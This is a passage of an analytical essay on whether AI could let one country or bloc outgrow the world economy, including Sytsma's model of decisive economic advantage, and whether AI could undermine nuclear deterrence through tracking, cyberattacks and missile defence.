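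He finds it plausible that AI could lift the United States over that line. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is weak support, though, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of output elsewhere. If the United States grew at 20% a year while everyone else grew at 2%, it would need almost seven years to go from a quarter of world output to a half, much longer than current leads in AI, which are a matter of months.

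A bloc of allies could start with a larger share of world output than any single country. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of world output. Without Australia, their share would fall below half, though his list leaves out other allies such as South Korea.

No country makes everything it needs. To build advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He doesn't think this would stop a determined leader, because very fast growth would soon make up the loss, and the leader could withdraw from trade gradually instead.

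The time to recover depends on how fast the economy is growing when the break comes. An economy that doubles every year recovers from such a fall in about nineteen months, but one growing at 10% a year needs more than eleven years. The example assumes that both sides suffer equally. If a leader with an output of 60 fell to a third while a follower with 40 fell only to a half, both would be left with 20, and the leader would have lost its majority. A leader would therefore do better to wait until its growth was very fast and it could make for itself what its most important foreign suppliers provide. It would have to keep trading until then.

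### Copying

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology would spread to other countries. A country behind the frontier can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power, and the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

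To outgrow the world, a leader would have to block most of the ways its technology spreads to other countries. It would need to keep out spies and hackers, prevent rivals from training their models on its models' outputs, and keep new chips and robots away from anyone who might take them apart. It would also have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Each sale makes the seller and the country richer, but foreigners also learn something from it, and the seller has no reason to care about that. So the government would have to forbid trades that raise national income to gain a larger share of a smaller world economy. A democracy might find this hard to justify, especially if it meant shutting out other democracies.

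Another reason to expect diffusion is that a country that led in AI would have abundant mental work to sell, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. The most profitable use of American AI might be to guide workers in Germany in building robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. German firms could keep most of the profit if several American AI companies competed for the work. But if only one company had such AI, it could charge monopoly prices and might also instruct its systems not to help customers copy its technology.

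On the other hand, copying may be too slow to help, as Kokotajlo argued about leaks, because a copy made at human speed could be obsolete before it worked. But the followers would have AI too, and copying a finished product should be easier than inventing it. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's could probably keep up, but one with much weaker AI might not. Control over access to AI and chips therefore seems more important here than control over any other product.

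Davidson thinks two kinds of actor might try to outgrow the rest of the world: a small group that had taken power in a coup, and a bloc of allies that wanted to leave authoritarian states behind. The bloc seems more likely to him, because the United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips to China. A bloc led by China could do the same to them.

### Would a winning bloc hold together?

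If a hundred people held equal shares of the world economy, fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Twenty-six of the fifty-one could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that members might take the risk, share an ideology, or use AI to make binding promises. He adds that a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. This last answer is good, but it only helps a country that produces more than half of world output by itself. For the allied bloc, the worry is more serious than he allows, because the United States produces almost half of the bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States and any one partner could outgrow the rest of the bloc. Smaller allies would have good reason to ask for guarantees first,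 or to keep trading with outsiders.

### Unclaimed resources

Economic growth must end at some point, and followers could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that a leader might make its position permanent before then by capturing most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise its output by a factor of a billion, unless it ran out of raw materials first.

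Suppose the leader has 90% of world output when the solar system's resources become usable, and it takes 90% of them. Its share has not increased, but followers who later learn to use the same technology can no longer catch up, because the energy already belongs to someone else.

It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others realised that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. Davidson thinks the first to arrive might have a large enough advantage to take nearly all the resources, but he does not try to settle this.

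### One company

A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control almost all of the world's mental work, but it would still need factories and machines. No company could buy the world's existing stock of physical capital, which Davidson values at about $400 trillion.

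An AI company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to build up its own capital before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided to assume that the race starts after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing machines, which made him somewhat more optimistic about the company's chances.

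A company is easier to coordinate than a country and could more easily refuse trades that would help its rivals. But its government would see that the company's growing industrial power might soon make it stronger than the country's army, and would have strong reason to intervene. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, which seems right unless the government is already on its side.

### What economists expect

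Most economists expect nothing like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would outperform people at many tasks and robots would do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that case, their median forecast for American growth was 3.5% a year. If the United States grew at 3.5% and everyone else at 2%, the American share of world output would take about 75 years to rise from a quarter to a half.

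So the disagreement is only partly about how good AI will get. Robots that can do nearly all industrial work are close to what Trammell and Korinek assume when they predict a dramatic acceleration. The economists pointed out that power plants and robot factories take years to build, that past technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to think that machines able to build more machines would never speed growth up by much. The economists weren't very sure either. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was 1% to 7%.

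AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that forecasters disagree about whether AI can do work that has no clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios include 18% annual growth. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the data favoured the sceptics, because fewer than a tenth of firms in most sectors used AI and research showed no general speed-up, but both measures would lag behind a real change.

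### A second Great Divergence?

For centuries, most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then the Industrial Revolution made some countries grow much faster than the rest, which historians call the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another. The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis, and the estimates it collects for narrower AI mostly range from a 1% to a 45% rise in output, usually over about ten years. Even if American output rose by 45% and other countries gained nothing, the American share of world output would only rise from 25% to about 33%.

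The report shows how concentrated the inputs to AI are. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10–20% of the total. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, against $9 billion in China, though Chinese public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The technology has spread much more evenly. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Americans account for just 19% of ChatGPT's traffic. This spread is roughly what we would expect if Davidson's diffusion objection is right.

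The first Great Divergence is also a better precedent for a bloc outgrowing the rest of the world than for a single country doing so. Britain industrialised first, but other countries copied it, and the lasting gap was between the industrial countries as a group and everyone else.

American growth has recently been strong, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). But quarterly figures vary widely. Growth was 0.1% in early 2025 and 4% one quarter later (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter, and an economist quoted in *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) expects AI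 investment to slow in 2027.

Much of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the third quarter. Imports of chips and other AI goods also surged, which held growth down and shows that the boom still relies on foreign suppliers.

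## When does an economic lead feed itself?

A country that uses AI in more of its offices and factories finds the AI's flaws sooner, and a country that earns more from AI can buy more chips. Either process could widen a lead even while the technology spreads to rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models a leader and a follower to work out when this would happen. It defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a state of competition in which the leader's economic lead feeds itself until the follower cannot restore the balance. In Davidson's argument, the leader wins because its economy is larger, but in Sytsma's model the two economies can start at the same size, as long as one country has slightly better AI or uses slightly more of it.

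### Four gaps and three equations

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means parity, 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% ahead, and 4.6 means that it is a hundred times ahead. The gaps are:

- *x*, technology quality: how much a given amount of work, by people or AI, produces
- *z*, deployment: how far the economy has turned AI into working labour
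- *h*, hardware: the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI
- *y*, income per person

Quality and deployment are separate because companies can be slow to use the AI they could buy. OpenAI's finance chief complains of this in Estrada (2026), *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*. The income gap is *y* = *x* + *z* if investment responds quickly to productivity, but takes some years to reach that level if investment responds slowly.

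The other three gaps change each year as follows (λx, λz and λh are single symbols):

x′ = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ξ + λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ψ + λh·h + μ·y

The leader's advantage in AI quality grows when the leader learns from using more of its AI. Better AI is worth using more widely, so the leader's advantage in deployment grows too, unless it runs short of hardware. Higher income pays for more hardware. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent head starts that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade.

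Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative value means that the gap tends to close, because the follower copies or invests. At −0.14, the gap would halve in five years. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's better AI widens the quality gap without help from the rest of the economy. The other parameters describe how one gap affects another. For example, if β is 0.2, a 10% lead in deployment adds about 2% a year to the leader's lead in quality.

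### The deployment flywheel

Suppose that the head starts are over and there is plenty of hardware. The first two equations then reduce to x′ = λx·x + β·z and z′ = ρ·x + λz·z. To find out whether the gaps grow, look for a solution in which both grow at the same rate *g*, so that x′ = gx and z′ = gz. This gives (g − λx)x = βz and (g − λz)z = ρx. Multiplying these together and cancelling xz leaves

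(g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ

The two solutions for *g* add up to λx + λz, and their product is λxλz − βρ. The gaps close from any starting point only if both solutions are negative, which requires

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

An intelligence explosion always breaks the second condition, because λz is negative throughout the model. But the condition can also fail when λx and λz are both negative, through a loop called the deployment flywheel. A lead in deployment improves the leader's AI, and the better AI extends the lead in deployment. If this loop is stronger than the follower's copying, the lead grows, even though each gap would close without the loop.

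Take λx = λz = −0.14, so that λxλz = 0.0196:

- If β = ρ = 0.1, then βρ = 0.01 and the gaps shrink. When *x* and *z* are equal, they shrink by 4% a year.
- If β = ρ = 0.2, then βρ = 0.04. The log gaps grow by 6% a year and double in about 12 years.

If *x* and *z* both start at 0.1 in the growing case, and capital adjusts freely, the leader's income starts 22% above the follower's. After 12 years the leader would be only about 50% richer, which many governments might regard as ordinary good fortune. But the leader's income reaches five times the follower's after 35 years and a hundred times after 52. The ratio speeds up because its logarithm grows at a steady percentage rate. This projection assumes that β and ρ stay the same for all 52 years, which is a long time.

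### The hardware reinvestment loop

In that example the leader always has enough chips. If chips run short, the leader cannot run all the AI it would like to, and the flywheel slows. Even so, Sytsma argues that scarce hardware can become a barrier to the follower, because the richer bloc can add capacity faster. The leader's income buys hardware, which runs more AI, and the leader learns from running it and earns more.

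When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The parameter ρ has dropped out because the leader already wants to deploy more AI than it can run, and wanting more would have no effect. With λx = λh = −0.14 and β = 0.2, the gaps shrink by about 1% a year if μ is 0.05. If μ is 0.1, they grow by 6% a year, as fast as in the flywheel example.

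Something like this loop exists inside companies. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, describes how OpenAI's revenue pays for computing power, which leads to better models, then more customers and more revenue. Between 2023 and 2025, the company's computing capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures fit the theory, but rivals may have grown just as fast, in which case OpenAI's lead did not grow.

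The record between countries is less favourable to the theory. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but no durable lead in capability. In a summary of his report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma replies that rivals can converge in capability while the gaps in deployment and infrastructure persist. That is true, but his loop needs the extra hardware to improve the leader's technology. If β were zero, no value of μ in his range would make the lead feed itself. The convergence so far suggests that β is small or that copying is fast.

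### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation).

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, quality gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research; estimates of a software explosion |
| λz, deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
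| λh, hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, effect of quality on deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ, effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| τ, force of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

About half of the runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. From a start at parity, that means the leader's economy grows about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The share depended on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted:

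| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gaps were closing in about a fifth of all runs. The remaining runs count as DEAs because the gaps were set to grow, but after 20 years the leader in those runs was only 30% richer on average.

An intelligence explosion was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware loop produced the gap in 80 of the other runs, and the deployment flywheel produced it in 2. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

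The figure of one half depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Every value between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, so about five eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest. Reweighting the runs to give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance would lower the overall figure to about 20%.

The top of the range is a rough figure. Sytsma starts from Forethought's estimate of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumes that half of software progress matters to the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. This gives a rate at which the log gap would widen. He then uses that rate as λx, which multiplies the gap, so in the simulations the widening also accelerates.

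The head starts are also generous. An average head start lasting 24 months makes the leader about seven times as rich before any feedback begins. β and ρ are very high in most runs. If both are 0.5, the middle of their range, and λx and λz are −0.14, the log gaps double every two years while the hardware lasts. With the same two λ values, about nine draws in ten would satisfy the flywheel condition. The model still produced almost no hundredfold gaps without an intelligence explosion, because the leader nearly always ran short of hardware first. So in this model, a leader without an intelligence explosion needs to outbuild its rivals in data centres.

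### What the follower could do

Sytsma then reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, letting the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs for expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

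| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Most of this follows from the equations. Medium denial cuts β and μ by a fifth and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. In the hardware example above, this turns growth of 6% a year into a slight decline. But if λx is 0.25, the middle of the range for an intelligence explosion, denial only lowers it to 0.21, and the quality gap still grows by more than 20% a year. Containment mainly changes ρ and λz, which don't affect the hardware loop, so growth in the hardware example only falls to just over 5%.

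Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost equally well from any of the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it was far more effective than weaker denial. Some of the apparent successes may only be delays. When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap without an explosion, it still postponed the gap by about seven years. A delay that long would push many of the slower cases past the end of the simulation.

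The policies resemble American export controls on China, but in the model the follower imposes them on the leader. A follower can do this only if it or its allies control something the leader cannot replace.

### Testing the assumptions

Like Trammell and Korinek's equation, the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that the loops are weaker while people still do much of the work but regain their strength as AI takes over. They regain it only if AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If some human work is indispensable, extra AI helps less and less, so the flywheel would slow as deployment grew. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in his formula (below 1 means that each needs the other) and a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, 1% more AI raises effective labour by only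 about 0.01%.

The equations are also linear, so a follower closes the same fraction of a gap each year however far behind it is. Sytsma accepts that if copying speeds up as the gap widens, the gap may settle at a "very large, but finite" size. It need not be very large. Suppose that in the flywheel example that reached a hundredfold gap in 52 years, the half-life of each gap instead falls steadily from five years to three and a half as *x* and *z* rise to 0.6. Copying then cancels the flywheel, and the leader's income levels off at 3.3 times the follower's.

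An upper limit on quality would have a similar effect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses an argument that cheaply trained models eventually approach the best ones on any performance measure with such a limit. The economic value of AI may not have one.

In the Great Divergence, however, copying was too slow to stop the gap from growing. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, although industrial technology eventually reached the whole world. On a logarithmic scale the gap has doubled, but this took two centuries rather than 12 years. Mali was also never an industrial rival to Britain the way China is to the United States.

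Finally, the model assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, however fast the leader hands work over to them. It also leaves out alliances and military force. Sytsma takes no position on whether a DEA would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, and it might not, because a country with a hundredth of its rival's income could still have nuclear weapons.

### Which parameters could be measured now?

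Analysts track the quality gap in months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as a possible future gap. Converting a lag into *x* also requires knowing how fast useful quality grows. Seven months is a log gap of 0.4 if useful quality doubles every year, but less than 0.06 if it rises by 10% a year.

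A steady lag doesn't reveal λx either, because fast copying with fast innovation by the leader can produce the same lag as slow copying with slow innovation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model in which the spread of ideas closes 10.6% of the capability gap every month. This is more than four times the fastest rate that Sytsma allows, though the comparison is rough because Gan does not measure capability in logarithms. At that rate, the flywheel in the example above would work only if β and ρ each exceeded about 0.42, rather than 0.14. But the 10.6% figure isn't a measurement either. Gan chose it to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped.

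Surveys of AI use and records of construction times could give reasonable estimates of λz and λh. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) presents an earlier model of growth with and without autonomous AI. Its results depended most on how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides and on how much an economy invests in computing, which suggests that both are also worth watching.

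That investment might seem to give μ directly. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure ran at about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world GDP. In the hardware example, the loop starts to feed itself when μ passes about 0.058, or nearly 6% of GDP on Sytsma's scale.

The scale is doubtful, so we can't safely conclude that the threshold is far away. In his own equation for ordinary capital, two blocs that save the same share of their income end up with capital in proportion to their incomes, whatever that share is. If hardware behaved the same way, μ would be 0.14 in the example, and the loop would feed itself at any level of spending as long as β was above zero. A better measure would be how much faster the leader's hardware grows when its relative income rises.

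β matters most for a lead without an intelligence explosion, because both loops depend on it. An AI company could estimate part of it by training two otherwise identical models, one with what it had learned from its customers' use and one without, and comparing how well they work.

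## Could AI let one state disarm another?

The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani used this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours about their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear deterrence. If they are right, even the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's model would not give a leader a DSA over a nuclear-armed follower, unless the leader could also disarm it.

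In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why the size of a nuclear arsenal matters so little. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, even while losing a war. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government that faces conquest cares a great deal. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, likewise reject the idea that the United States needs a larger or better arsenal to get its way with other nuclear powers.

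A counterforce strike targets a rival's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two states could still devastate the other after being hit first, so neither can gain by attacking.

Pimpale lists three conditions for deterrence to work. Leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive an attack, and the retaliation must do more damage than the attacker will accept. AI might weaken all three.

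### Cutting off the order

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI that is very good at finding software flaws might let an attacker blind the early warning system or delay the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess from outside.

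Fearon replies that states can disconnect the most important parts from other networks. He also points out that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. A cyberattack could therefore give the attacker time to launch a nuclear strike, but it could not replace the strike.

A few minutes could matter a lot because many nuclear states are prepared to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before the attacker's warheads land. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, while a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten.

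Killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear strike seems to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff stopped answering after an attack.

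### Finding the weapons

States protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and having a lot of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better guidance and better sensors are undermining the first two. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If one warhead's failure doesn't make another's more likely, firing two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 standing in 1985 and would leave about two today.

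Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles between hiding places. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through, and AI is well suited to searching them. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where each launcher might be. AI could therefore help without finding a launcher's exact location, because halving that area roughly halves the number of warheads needed.

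Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests using a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites could look for submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also think a combination of new technologies could track submarines, launchers and bombers continuously.

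There is some precedent for tracking missile submarines. The Belfer Center brief notes that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet one during parts of the Cold War. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical reason to think American submarines are becoming vulnerable. The evidence for vulnerability is good for silos, mixed for mobile launchers and weak for quiet submarines that can reach the open ocean.

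### Ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the probability for each submarine rises to 0.99, the chance of finding all ten is about 90%. To have a 99% chance of finding them all, the attacker needs a probability of 0.999 for each.

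The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If it finds each of ten submarines with probability 0.99 and sinks each one it finds with probability 0.99, it destroys all ten only 82% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The assumption of independence matters a lot because the attacker would probably use the same sensors and software against every submarine. If a breakthrough had a 95% chance of revealing all ten submarines and a 5% chance of revealing none, each submarine would still have a 95% chance of being found, but the chance of finding all ten would be 95% instead of 60%. Failure would also be much worse, because it would always leave all ten submarines undetected, whereas nearly four in five failures with independent searches would leave only one.

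An error that affects every detection at once instead lowers the attacker's odds. Suppose the attacker's software is right about each of ten submarines 99% of the time, which gives it about a 90% chance of finding them all. If there is also a 10% chance that the defender has learned how the software works and is feeding it false signals, the chance of finding all ten falls to about 81%. The software could report ten confident detections whether or not it was being deceived.

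Finding every submarine is easier when fewer are at sea. Pimpale thinks the best time to attack would be in peacetime and without warning, when bombers are at their bases, mobile launchers are in their garages and only a handful of submarines are at sea. If three are at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, it has an 86% chance of finding all three. However, a leader is most likely to consider such an attack during a crisis, when the other side has probably sent out more of its forces.

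### Stopping what survives

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage eleven and would stop them all only about 63% of the time. This assumes the attack includes no decoys, which are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

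Pimpale argues that AI could change this by making interceptors cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses the spending race. In his view, AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, and a superpower might then afford around 100,000 interceptors in space.

Pimpale expects AI to cut costs by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. That would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile. In his example of a winning defence, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundred times less than before. Even a factor of ten looks hard to reach. Research and overheads make up about 50–70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI made all of that free. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and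 parts. He thinks parts could become much cheaper too, because their prices include the suppliers' own research and testing.

But his argument can hold even if interceptors cost more than missiles. If a first strike destroys 90% of a rival's missiles, the rival must build ten missiles for each one that survives. An interceptor that costs ten times as much as a missile then breaks even, leaving aside the cost of the strike. So missile defences that would be hopeless against a full arsenal could be worth building for a state that planned to strike first, which is one reason rivals find them threatening.

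How many missiles the attacker must stop depends on how much damage it will accept. Most academic theorists think that even a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Supporters of "damage limitation" argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Damage limitation has long been part of official American thinking, and a workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) confirms that the United States still keeps forces for it. Better sensors cannot settle how much damage a government will accept. A government that expected to lose a war anyway might accept losses that would be unthinkable in peacetime.

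### What the defender can do

A state that feared disarmament would have many ways to respond, and some of them would make nuclear war more likely.

| Countermeasure | How it protects retaliation | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys, nets over roads, false submarine noises | The attacker has more targets to check | Little by itself |
| Deeper bunkers and disconnected networks | Bombs and hackers have trouble reaching command posts | Little by itself |
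| Dispersal of launchers, bombers and submarines | The attacker has a larger area to search | More accidents, and rivals may think an attack is coming |
| More warheads and launchers | More weapons survive | An arms race |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attacker can destroy them | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated launch authority | Retaliation no longer depends on a few leaders | More people could launch by mistake or without permission |
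| Nuclear torpedoes or hidden bombs | Missile defence can't stop them | Accidents or theft far from their owner's control |

Russia is already developing an example of the last row, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. Fearon thinks American missile defences helped prompt the project. He also suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

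An incident in 1983 shows the danger of launch on warning. The Soviet early warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided to report it as a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that an officer who trusted an AI system too much might not make the same decision. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. If so, a state that makes its rival feel vulnerable also makes that rival more likely to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

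Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced technology. Pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he thinks an attacker with better AI would learn to defeat such measures faster than the defender could devise new ones. AI could also help the defender hide. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than surveillance.

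The defender has an important advantage, because it only has to leave the attacker in doubt about whether a disarming strike would work. But some countermeasures take so long to prepare that work on them has to start years before they are needed. The first of the American navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines will take about eleven years to build, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

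### Would a leader ever be confident enough?

An attacker can test many parts of a disarming strike by practising on its own submarines, following foreign ones in peacetime and firing missiles at dummy silos. But showing with 95% confidence that a sensor finds submarines at least 99% of the time would take about 300 searches in a row without a miss, all under conditions that resemble the real attack. The defender could also change its behaviour at any time, and no attacker can rehearse a strike on every submarine, silo and launcher at once.

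Cyberattacks are similarly hard to test. An attacker can't safely try its malware on a rival's nuclear command system, because the rival might think a war had started. It has to practise on a copy, which is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network.

AI could improve simulations of the whole attack. But Fearon doubts that anybody could tell whether their estimates of success were accurate, since there would be no real attacks to compare them with. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system and be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on its findings.

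Leaders have passed up such opportunities before. Pimpale describes the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s and a secret American study from 1983, which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At about that time, the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines, but it did not attack.

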